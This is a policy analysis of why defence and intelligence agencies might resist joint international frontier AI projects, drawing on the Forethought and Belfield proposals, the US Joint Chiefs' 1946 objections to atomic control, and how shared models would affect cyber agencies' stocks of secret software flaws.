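# Why defence and intelligence agencies object to internationalizing frontier AI, and how to judge their objections

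## What a joint AI project would ask defence and intelligence agencies to give up

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, chiefly in the United States and China, under the laws of their home governments. Some researchers and politicians want to internationalize frontier AI, which means moving decisions about building, holding or using it from one state to a body of several states. The most ambitious proposal is a joint project, an organisation through which several governments develop or control frontier AI together. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably resist, because they already use these models and would have to share control of them. How much they would lose varies greatly between proposals.

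A developer trains a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a large computer file. Anyone with a copy can run the model, or alter it with further training (fine-tuning), without asking the developer. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2×10^25 operations and thought a run of 10^29 possible by 2030, on tens of millions of chips drawing five gigawatts. Inspectors can find a data centre of that size but can't easily find a copied file, so many proposals govern training through compute and call for the weights to be guarded.

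### Four powers and who holds them

A state can give up four powers over frontier AI: training models, holding their weights, running them, and deciding what they are used for. When a ministry rents a model over the internet from a foreign company, the company holds the weights, runs the model and can change the terms. If the ministry has the weights on its own servers, it can run and alter the model itself, but the model will be outdated in a few years unless somebody trains a new one. Defence planners call a capability sovereign if a state can use, repair and change it without another's permission. Sovereign AI requires at least the weights and some compute, and in the long run probably the ability to train models too.

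A state's national security establishment would judge such a loss. It consists of the armed forces, the defence ministry, the intelligence agencies and the officials who direct them. In the United States, the president commands the Department of War (the administration's name since 2025 for the Department of Defense, or Pentagon), the armed services, and the intelligence agencies that the director of national intelligence coordinates. These agencies include the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon and intercepts foreign communications. The intelligence side also has a say over the civilian AI industry. The White House launched a task force with six frontier developers in October 2026. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, the director of national intelligence may let the companies set up their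 own body for safety and security standards.

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and the Ministry of State Security runs civilian intelligence. Britain has the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and MI6 and MI5 for foreign and domestic intelligence. In France, the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, is part of the armed forces ministry, and the domestic one, the DGSI, is under the interior ministry.

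Of the four, the US and China have companies at or near the frontier that their governments can draw on, so a ban on national training would take away something they already have. Britain and France have strong researchers and some companies, but the ban would mostly rule out something they might do later. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Washington summit that partners in NATO and the Five Eyes (the intelligence-sharing group of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) cannot match American scale (The Next Web, *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace*, 2026). An ally in that position might gain more from a joint project than it gave up.

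### An allied project, with votes or without

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is one of the few proposals that include treaty language. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill tentatively thinks a joint project to build it is desirable, but he calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The specifics are still worth taking literally, because a defence ministry would read them that way.

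The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%, an average of under 2% each. Countries that follow the rules without joining would share 10% of the equity, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could invest but not vote.

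Most decisions take a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds. These include which company does the development, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and any amendment to the treaty. The United States could block any of these but would give up the power to make them by itself. With the support of all eight other founders, it would have 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds required.

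MacAskill's summary also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States would therefore have to persuade five allies under the summary, but under the treaty text it could in principle ignore them all and get the missing 15 points from later investors. MacAskill also leaves open how to count shares that companies own. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares weren't counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone under the treaty text.

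Here is what the Forethought plan does to each of the four powers.

**Training.** Members need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. They must also accept oversight to verify that they are not giving the model any meaningful ability to automate AI research. A ministry that wanted to train a classified model above the threshold would therefore have to disclose it to an organisation that includes eight other founding governments. Smaller runs are unrestricted, and fine-tuning, which usually takes far less compute, seems to be too. The project can move the threshold as algorithms improve.

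**Holding.** If the technology allows, the project encrypts the weights and gives each founding member a part, and nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree. Cryptographers have known how to do this with a secret key for decades: split it into nine pieces so that any six rebuild it and five reveal nothing. This rule counts governments and ignores equity, so the American 52% is no help. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, and six of its partners could in principle unlock them without it. (To run a model at all, somebody has to decrypt it somewhere, so the scheme protects a stored copy better than a working one.)

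Under MacAskill's proposal, half of the project's compute would sit in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. He says this is meant to stop the US government from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. He concedes that the United States might not accept this, and suggests a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips. In either version, a military would rely on machines that another government could switch off, which would matter most in an emergency.

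Agencies would no longer decide for themselves how the models are used, because the project would own them. Members would get a share of the profits, influence over decisions, the right to buy advanced chips, and paid access to whichever models the project makes available.

The draft treaty neither bans nor explicitly permits members' own military use of the AI, and it has no national security exemption, the kind of clause that leaves military or intelligence activity outside an agreement. Other provisions could still restrict such use. Countries in good standing, and through them members, receive commitments that nobody will use the AI to violate any country's national sovereignty. An agency that breaks into foreign networks would want to know whether that covers its work. MacAskill also wants the rules that shape the model's behaviour to prevent it from being loyal to any single country,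 which would be an odd property in a weapon system or an intelligence tool. Non-members lose their good standing if they launch cyber attacks on members, but the draft has no matching rule for members that attack others.

One likely reason for the gap is that MacAskill took Intelsat as a model. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and owned a global network of communications satellites, and most of its business was commercial. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) rests on the expectation that AGI will also serve mainly commercial purposes. That may well be true of revenue, but it doesn't help a defence ministry much, because the same AI model can serve both civilian and military purposes, and the ministry cares about the military part however small it is.

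Belfield's plan for a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" would require Washington to give up far less. He considers voting schemes but expects the United States to reject them for fear of gridlock or of losing a vote. He thinks the American government would more likely make the decisions itself and notify or consult its allies and the companies. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and received tiered access while the United States kept first access. Allies could complain or leave. They might also get more than a rented service, because the project could give the model weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which could fine-tune them under monitoring to prevent copying and dangerous changes.

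Even here the Pentagon would lose some secrecy, since partners would learn when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. In later stages, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, so separate national projects would decline even without a ban. An allied ministry that hoped to build its own frontier model would lose the most.

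A joint project could go ahead without the United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" and argues that this is essential to their sovereignty and national security. The project would be a way for those states to gain the ability to train advanced AI.

### Projects with rivals, and limits without a project

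Nobody has planned a project that includes rivals in as much detail as the allied one. MacAskill's draft proposes inviting China as a non-founding member, so the allied project could come to include a rival if China chose to invest. China would then get some votes and a seat on the board if it invested more than 1%, but it would not hold any part of the encrypted weights. MacAskill also considers a global project under the United Nations, which he judges more legitimate but less feasible, with a risk of stalemate in the Security Council. Belfield calls a project shared by the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that adversaries could work together on particle physics and the International Space Station because the military implications were slight, whereas a partner in frontier AI would be in a good position to steal the technology.

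Under the remaining design, states keep developing AI nationally but accept common limits. Belfield outlines an international agency that monitors each country's own regulation, backed by an agreement to withhold advanced chips from states that stay outside. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for a similar arrangement, with mandatory testing before release and possibly an international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The day after the call, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for ways to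 evaluate and verify frontier capabilities (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

| Power | Allied project led by the US | Project that includes rivals | National development under limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Forethought: large runs need approval. Belfield: chip sales favour the project | Rivals get a say in approvals | Stays national, below agreed ceilings or after tests |
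| Holding weights | Forethought: founders hold encrypted parts. Belfield: US agencies guard them, licensed bodies may get copies | Depends on whether rivals get a part | Stays national |
| Running models | Forethought: deployment needs two thirds. Belfield: the US comes first | Rivals get a say in deployment | Stays national, perhaps with inspection |
| Deciding uses | Forethought: silent on members' military use. Belfield: Washington decides | Members would have to negotiate it with rivals | Stays national, apart from specific bans |

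### What officials have said, and what analysts infer

An objection is "stated" if an agency or official has made it in public, and "inferred" if analysts deduce it from conduct or interests. Few objections to joint AI projects have been stated, and no serving defence or intelligence official in any of the four countries appears to have commented publicly on a specific proposal.

The closest statements come from American political leaders. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", though open to coordinating with other countries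 on cybersecurity threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Trump's words matter a lot because he commands the agencies. But he was attacking oversight, and the reason he gave was growth. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. Neither man mentioned custody of weights or the loss of a military tool.

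Intelligence officials came closer to that subject in a dispute over a supplier. When the Pentagon moved to ban Anthropic's products, senior NSA officials argued that losing the company's Mythos model would make it far harder to find and patch vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers can exploit) in the Pentagon's own systems. A recently departed official said that shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is good evidence that the NSA would fight to keep a model it relies on. It supports an objection to a joint project only if the project might withhold the model, which Forethought's rules allow and Belfield's make unlikely for Washington. Speaking only for himself, the retired US general Dees (2026) argued in *A retired general's warning* that America can't fight an AI arms race on technology it doesn't control.

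Recent government conduct also suggests reluctance, though it has more than one possible explanation. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States and China declined to join a declaration on military AI that about a third of the countries at a summit in Spain accepted. This is consistent with military reluctance, but the American refusal is also consistent with the Trump administration's general dislike of multilateral texts. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes how the United States kept allies from using the strongest American models that summer, then lifted the export controls while the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access. A government that guards access so closely would probably object to giving eight allies pieces of the model weights, though the same episode gives those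 allies a reason to want them.

Less is on record outside the United States, and most of it comes from diplomats. At the Security Council in September 2026, Russia's representative said that states should decide controls on AI at the national level, while France's foreign minister called for a global governance mechanism and China's ambassador called for solidarity and cooperation, according to the Chinese state news agency report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). None of them was speaking for a defence ministry or an intelligence service. For China, Britain and France, the military case against a joint project is therefore almost entirely inferred.

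## The objections the US Joint Chiefs raised to international atomic control in 1946

The best-documented case of a military judging a plan to put a technology under international control dates from January 1946, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services and the president's military chief of staff) approved a memorandum on how international control of atomic energy would affect American security. They classified the memorandum, SM-4810, as top secret, so outsiders at the time would have had to infer the military's objections. The silence of today's agencies is therefore only weak evidence that they have no objections.

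### The plans for an atomic authority

The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no other country could yet make one. In November President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission to work out controls, and the Soviet Union agreed in December. The General Assembly set up the commission on 24 January 1946, one day after the chiefs approved SM-4810. The chiefs therefore had no detailed plan to assess and were commenting on the commission's aims, which were to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and protect states that complied from those that cheated.

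The American plan came in two versions. In March 1946 a board of consultants to the State Department published the first, *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after David Lilienthal, who chaired the board, and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that oversaw it. The board thought inspection alone would fail. It wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, while states kept the safe activities. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed.

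Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN commission, and Baruch changed it. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he left more of the mining to private industry, wanted Soviet resources surveyed first, and insisted on swift punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. Baruch presented this plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a nearly opposite proposal, under which states would ban atomic weapons at once, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, keep the veto, and punish violators under their own laws.

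### What the chiefs objected to

SM-4810 starts from the claim that a peaceful atomic industry would put any country within "a short step" of a bomb. Reactors and bombs used the same materials, and the chiefs thought it harder to produce the materials than to turn them into a weapon. A government could also divert them bit by bit over a long period, which even thorough inspectors might miss. The chiefs concluded that know-how for industrial use needed the same secrecy as know-how for the bomb. (The Acheson-Lilienthal division between safe and dangerous activities was an attempt to get round this problem.)

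The chiefs also thought that inspection among sovereign states could never be perfect, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". They didn't say what the percentage measured. If it means the share of bomb material that inspectors can account for, a country with enough for 500 bombs could hide enough for five, and the chiefs believed that relatively few bombs could kill millions of people. Missing 1% of a country's tanks would matter much less, because the objection depends on how much damage a small evasion can do. For AI, the corresponding worry is a single stolen copy of the model weights.

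The chiefs also saw problems with the inspectors. To recognise a bomb programme, inspectors would need to know how to make a bomb. The chiefs doubted that any great power would trust reports from foreigners, and foreigners in American factories would also learn commercial secrets. The chiefs considered letting each country inspect itself while an international force checked its work, as governments did for narcotics, but rejected this because people all over the world could still buy drugs if they paid enough.

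Some officers were more willing to let foreign inspectors into American factories. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) records an August discussion between Baruch's team and American officers assigned to the UN. Admiral Turner thought the United States should open all its industrial plants to inspection if other countries did the same. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, said it would not be difficult to hide any of the processes used at the Oak Ridge uranium plant inside a large American factory. If Groves was right, inspections under Turner's proposal would have made cheating riskier but would not have reliably exposed it.

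The chiefs expected the UN to break down if inspectors found a violation, because each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a response, even one directed at itself. They wanted all other states to treat a violation as an act of war. They admitted that this would probably lead to atomic war and that nobody knew whether it would work against a great power.

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the argument about the veto was irrelevant. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that he argued that once a state broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including declare war. This seems right, and the chiefs had partly conceded it by writing that the other nations would have to consult and agree among themselves. Wallace's reasoning doesn't apply to a veto over the everyday decisions of a joint project. Under the Forethought plan for AI, the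 United States would hold that kind of veto, so its allies would be the ones objecting.

In SM-4810, the chiefs wanted satisfactory controls in place before the United States disclosed any specialised technology, even for peaceful use, and wanted the amount of disclosure to depend on the strength of the safeguards. They would allow an exchange of basic theory, since they thought nobody could really control pure science in peacetime, but they opposed visits by large numbers of scientists who knew how to produce bomb material.

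This order is prudent for the country that is ahead, but it asks the other side to take the early risks. Wallace criticized Baruch's plan on these grounds in July 1946. He said that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

Finally, the chiefs wrote that the United States should not destroy its bombs. They recognized that keeping them would make it hard to forbid other countries to build their own, unless everyone accepted the United States as trustee, and they thought the Soviet Union unlikely to agree to that. They also considered a pool of bombs under the Security Council but found nowhere to keep it. The UN had no territory of its own, and sharing the bombs among several countries would give each of them a weapon ready for a surprise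 attack.

At the August meeting General Cabell suggested distributing bomb components among countries instead, so that no country could use a bomb alone and the Security Council could call in the parts. Others objected that a great power could veto the recall. Even with a simple majority vote, they said, nobody could use the bombs instantly, which defeated the purpose of keeping them. A defence ministry could raise the same objections to Forethought's similar proposal to divide encrypted model weights among nine governments.

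### The chiefs' own case for control

In the same memorandum, the chiefs also argued for international control. They thought atomic weapons favoured surprise attack and worked best against highly developed countries with concentrated industry. The United States was such a country, and they knew of no defence that could guarantee protection of its vital points. They also expected an arms race if control failed. So they recommended that the United States lead the search for controls and take "all possible action" before other countries had bombs and the American advantage waned.

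The chiefs had reached a similar position the previous autumn. Schnabel's official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1945-1947* (1996), describes how their planners first drafted a letter advising Truman to keep the bomb secret for as long as possible. Robert Lovett, the assistant secretary of war, objected that the American lead was a "wasting asset" that the country should use over the next five years to bargain for controls. General Marshall, then head of the army, agreed with him. The letter the chiefs sent in October 1945 recommended keeping the secrets for now and pressing hard for a political agreement while the monopoly lasted.

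In SM-4810 the chiefs urged action before the monopoly ended, but they also wrote that "progress should not be hurried" and that the government should examine every step painstakingly. They made disclosure depend on effective controls, which they considered virtually impossible in a world of fully sovereign states. They saw a world state as the ultimate solution but thought it unattainable for the time being. Schnabel writes that they did not expect adequate safeguards in the foreseeable future. In practice their position was close to opposition, even if they sincerely wanted the controls they described.

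### What Leahy, Nimitz and Eisenhower told Baruch

Baruch wrote to seven senior officers on 24 May 1946, asking how to enforce a ban on the bomb. Admiral Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff, replied that the United States should not accept limits on bomb production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies, and until methods of inspection and control had been developed, tested and found effective. Leahy proposed outlawing the use of atomic bombs except in retaliation authorised by a majority of the Security Council. He thought fear of punishment was the only promising way to make states comply.

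Admiral Nimitz, the head of the navy, did not believe that states would act together effectively against violators, and he doubted that Americans were ready to punish other countries automatically. But Schnabel reports that Nimitz went further than Leahy and wanted no individual nation to have atomic weapons, with the bomb materials under international control and completely effective inspection. Until these controls had been shown to work, Nimitz thought the United States should keep its advantage and use it to get good peace treaties.

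Eisenhower, then head of the army, wrote that American bombs deterred aggression and that no agreement should limit the country's ability to make or use them. He also wrote that international control was the only way to avoid atomic war. To reconcile these positions, he proposed moving step by step, starting with effective inspection, and he thought the Acheson-Lilienthal report offered a practical way to start.

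All three wanted inspection to be working before the United States gave anything up. They disagreed about punishment, the part of the plan Baruch cared about most.

The Joint Chiefs also left open whether any bombs should exist at the end of the process. In the August discussion, General Kenney wanted the United States to hold a stockpile in trust for the UN. General Lemnitzer feared that if no international body had bombs, a country would gain more by building some secretly. Gordon, a member of Baruch's team, gave the best reply. He argued that an attack can come with very little warning while bombs exist. If governments have destroyed them all, a cheat has to build new ones first, which gives the others longer to notice.

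The chiefs kept their conditions after Baruch resigned in January 1947. Later that year the secretaries of war and the navy, Patterson and Forrestal, forwarded a paper in which the chiefs still made atomic control the first step in regulating armaments, wanted inspection and punishments in place before each step, and opposed the veto. The chiefs also objected that limits on complicated weapons alone favor countries with more manpower over countries with better technology. A country with a lead in AI might well raise the same objection.

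### A forecast that was wrong by more than a decade

In a 1946 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a determined great power, starting from scratch with the information then available, would need five to seven years to make atomic explosives if the countries best able to make the specialised equipment helped. Without that help, it would need 15 to 20 years. That meant 1951 at the earliest and more probably the 1960s. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about three and a half years after the chiefs approved the memorandum.

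One reason is that the Soviet Union already had a bomb project during the war, which Stalin accelerated after Hiroshima. Its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, where Klaus Fuchs, a scientist in the British contingent, passed on information. Soviet scientists also had the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the project that the American government published in August 1945 with Groves's support. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The chiefs' assumption about "presently available information" might have covered the Smyth Report, but not what Fuchs knew.

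Espionage is probably only part of the explanation. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years, presumably without allowing for spies. From November 1945 Groves usually estimated twenty years. The chiefs' planners consulted Groves when they wrote SM-4810, and the top of their range matches his estimate.

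Groves based his forecast of a slow Soviet programme partly on uranium supply. In December 1945 he claimed that an Allied trust controlled 97% of the world's output, and he thought the Soviet Union lacked both high-grade ore and the techniques to use lower-grade ore. He treated the effort to corner the supply as a state secret, so few people could challenge his estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy rules had stifled Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, all of whom expected a faster Soviet programme. Because of secrecy, American planners also misjudged their own arsenal. In January 1946 a military committee drew up a war plan that called for 196 bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

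The error affected the advice because expecting a long monopoly made a slow schedule seem safe. At the August 1946 meeting, Groves said that the stages of international control would need at least five years, even if they overlapped. That schedule would have run until at least the summer of 1951, almost two years after the Soviet test, though the early stages might have halted the Soviet programme before it tested a bomb. If a ministry today advises waiting for better safeguards before it shares AI, its estimate of how long the national lead will last deserves as much scrutiny as the safeguards, preferably from people outside the office that produced it.

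### How far the military caused the failure

The chiefs had little influence on the plan. In May 1946, one of Baruch's aides asked the chiefs' UN representatives for advice, but they said they could give none until the chiefs had defined their position. The chiefs' individual letters reached Baruch on 18 June, four days after his speech. Schnabel quotes historians of the US Atomic Energy Commission who were struck by the chiefs' "apparent isolation from decision making".

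Baruch's plan contained much of what the chiefs wanted, including letting the US keep its bombs until late in the process and allowing no veto over punishing violations, but the chiefs were not the only people asking for such terms. In November 1945, Truman and his British and Canadian counterparts had already called for enforceable safeguards before disclosure, and leading senators insisted on proceeding by stages. Groves had more influence than the chiefs as a body. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's belief in a long monopoly directly to Groves.

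The UN commission approved a plan close to Baruch's on 31 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not resolve the dispute and sent it back to the commission. Talks continued without result until they were suspended in November 1949 (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). Washington and Moscow did not agree even to a partial ban on nuclear tests until 1963.

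Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international atomic control overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. The causes they list include military opposition, quarrels over Europe and Iran, confused policymaking in Washington, and an American government that by mid-1946 was negotiating only for propaganda. They also describe a deeper obstacle, which was that inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed so much that the Soviet Union would have seen it as a threat to its existence.

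Stalin's position is the strongest evidence that the chiefs did not decide the plan's fate. He committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building one. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the Soviet record is thinner than the American one, but if they are right about Stalin, more enthusiastic American officers could not have saved the plan. Moscow never accepted a plan, so we can't tell from this episode whether the chiefs could have stopped one that it had accepted.

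### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In the 1940s governments paid for atomic technology and controlled it, so Truman could in principle have offered it to an international authority. To bring frontier AI into a joint project, a government would first have to buy, license or seize the models from private companies, and its armed forces are only one of those companies' many customers. The companies might therefore be powerful allies for a defence ministry that opposed a joint project, or they might support the project despite the ministry's objections.

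AI's wide civilian use makes an even bigger difference. Hardly anyone was using peaceful atomic technology in 1946, so the chiefs could recommend withholding it until controls worked. They warned that an established industry would greatly complicate inspection. AI was already a major commercial technology worldwide when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, so it is too late to put safeguards in place before a civilian industry exists. The "short step" to military use can also now be taken from millions of ordinary uses rather than a few reactors.

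The chiefs were protecting a monopoly, and no country has one in frontier AI. A state therefore can't object that a joint project would give away something only it has, but it can still argue that the project would restrict it while a rival with comparable models stayed outside. Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference that would worry a defence ministry. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, additional warheads add little, but AI has no obvious level beyond which more capability stops being useful. An agreed ceiling could therefore put its members at a greater disadvantage each year if others ignored it.

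By 1946 the chiefs had seen what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, and they argued for control because they feared its use on American cities. There has been no comparable demonstration of the dangers of frontier AI, so anyone who wants a defence ministry to support a joint AI project still has to persuade it that its own country is exposed to the dangers the project would reduce.

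## Judging what cyber agencies would lose

Agencies that break into foreign networks have an especially direct reason to object to a joint project. Much of their work depends on knowing about software flaws that nobody else has found, and a shared model would help every member government find the same flaws. It would also help each of them repair its own systems. Whether a state loses overall therefore depends on how many of these flaws it knows about and how much it has to protect.

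### Why a secret flaw loses its value

An agency that finds a software vulnerability can tell the software's maker, who writes a fix (a patch) and sends it to customers. Or the agency can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers, either to read messages or to prepare to disable the computers in a war. The United States and Britain both have formal procedures for deciding which to do. The choice is hard because governments and companies around the world use many of the same products, so a flaw in a foreign ministry's network is often present in networks at home too.

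If a software maker learns of a flaw that an agency has kept secret, the agency loses access to every network whose owner installs the patch. If a rival state learns of the flaw, it can quietly fix its own computers. It can also use the flaw against the agency's own country, which may have left its computers unpatched to avoid revealing the secret. Theft of hacking tools does similar damage. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools widely attributed to the NSA, and in May the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

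A frontier model can read code far faster than people can, suggest where it is likely to fail, check whether a suspected flaw is real, and draft a patch. Anthropic has said that its Mythos model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Fixing flaws still tends to take longer than finding them, because somebody has to test each patch and install it on every affected machine. The Five Eyes have warned that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

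### What the NSA does with Mythos

Anthropic at first gave Mythos to only about 40 organisations because it thought the model's offensive abilities were too dangerous for a wider release. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two anonymous sources who said the NSA was using Mythos. At the time, the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

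The NSA seems to have used Mythos for defence first. TechRepublic describes the agency using the model on its own systems and then testing Microsoft's products for vulnerabilities. The testing could serve defence or offence, since both the Pentagon and foreign ministries use those products. An outsider watching the tests could not tell whether the NSA meant to report the flaws or keep them secret for offensive use.

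The evidence for offensive use is thinner. In June the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations". According to TechSpot's summary, half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the agency, customising the model and guiding its use. It is unclear whether they help with live hacking, or whether the NSA has used Mythos in any active campaign. One person close to the arrangement told the newspaper that the model would be useful for infiltrating foreign networks, but that does not show the agency has used it that way. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

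The fullest account is ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of the August article that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran. In it, current and former officials said the NSA was running critical tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. The unnamed former official made the remark about "unilateral disarmament" in the context of those tests.

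The argument depends on the word "unilateral". If the United States had shut off Mythos, it would have given up a tool while China kept developing its own. An allied project would not disarm anybody if its members could still use the model in cyber operations. A project that included China and bound both countries would be disarmament, but not unilateral. The argument does apply to an allied project that restricts its members' operations while China stays outside. Forethought's draft may describe such a project, since it promises that nobody will use the AI to violate another country's sovereignty.

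If the report about embedded engineers is right, the NSA wanted help from the people who built the model as well as the model itself. A joint project would have to supply such people, and they would see some of what the agency was trying to do. The NSA has apparently accepted this from an American company, but it might not from an organisation whose staff came from nine countries.

Serving officials have said little about any of this on the record. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to ChinaTechNews. He was describing how much the technology matters, and although it is easy to infer that he would object to sharing it, that remains an inference.

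### British and Chinese agencies

Like the NSA, GCHQ defends as well as spies, and its public arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helps protect British networks. British officials' public statements about frontier AI and cyber security mostly concern protection, and little is known about whether GCHQ uses these models to attack. Britain has no company with a model like Mythos, so GCHQ would not be handing over a national tool. It could lose some of the software flaws it keeps secret if other members searched the same software and found them. In return, it might get access to frontier models that Washington could not withdraw alone.

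American officials blame China's agencies for two campaigns during the Biden administration, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, which got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids without the help of a model like Mythos. ChinaTechNews reports a fear that Chinese models of similar power, perhaps only months away, would make such intrusions much easier. China can also find out about new flaws through its own rules, which since September 2021 have required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them.

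There is no public information on how Chinese agencies themselves use frontier models. Some Chinese officials have privately discussed a form of arms control for AI, according to the same article. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, said they "realize there is a gap in capability" and seem more interested in talks on AI than on nuclear weapons. A country that is behind has more to gain from sharing, so this interest is not evidence that China's cyber agencies would accept limits once they had caught up.

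### An example with 200 secret flaws

Suppose a state holds 200 secret vulnerabilities, and a rival searches the same software with its own model, which has a 0.2 probability of finding each one. The rival will find about 40, leaving about 160 secret. If the two states instead share a model, they will tend to notice the same mistakes. Suppose this raises the probability to 0.8. The rival will then find about 160, leaving only about 40 secret. By sharing, the state loses about 120 secrets, three quarters of those it would otherwise have kept.

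These probabilities are invented, and the real gap between them may be smaller. Separate models learn from much of the same public code, which raises the first probability. A shared model gives different answers on different runs and finds more with more compute, so two agencies using it would not produce identical lists, which lowers the second.

The first number, for the rival's own model, will also rise as that model improves. If it reached 0.6, the state would keep only 80 secrets without sharing, and it would lose 40 more by sharing instead of 120. American experts think China is perhaps six months or less behind in the most advanced models, according to ChinaTechNews. A stock of secret flaws may therefore be a wasting asset, as Lovett said of the American lead in atomic weapons.

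So far the example includes only the state's losses. Suppose the rival also holds 200 secret flaws and the model works equally well on both sides' flaws.

| | Separate models | Shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State's flaws that the rival has not found | 160 | 40 |
| Rival's flaws that the state has found and can repair | 40 | 160 |

The state loses 120 ways into foreign computers, and it can close 120 more ways into its own. To compare the two, let A be the number of secret flaws the state holds and B the number its rival holds. Let v be the value to the state of one flaw it holds, and d the damage it avoids by fixing one its rival holds. By sharing, the state loses 0.6 × A × v and gains 0.6 × B × d, so it benefits overall if B × d is greater than A × v.

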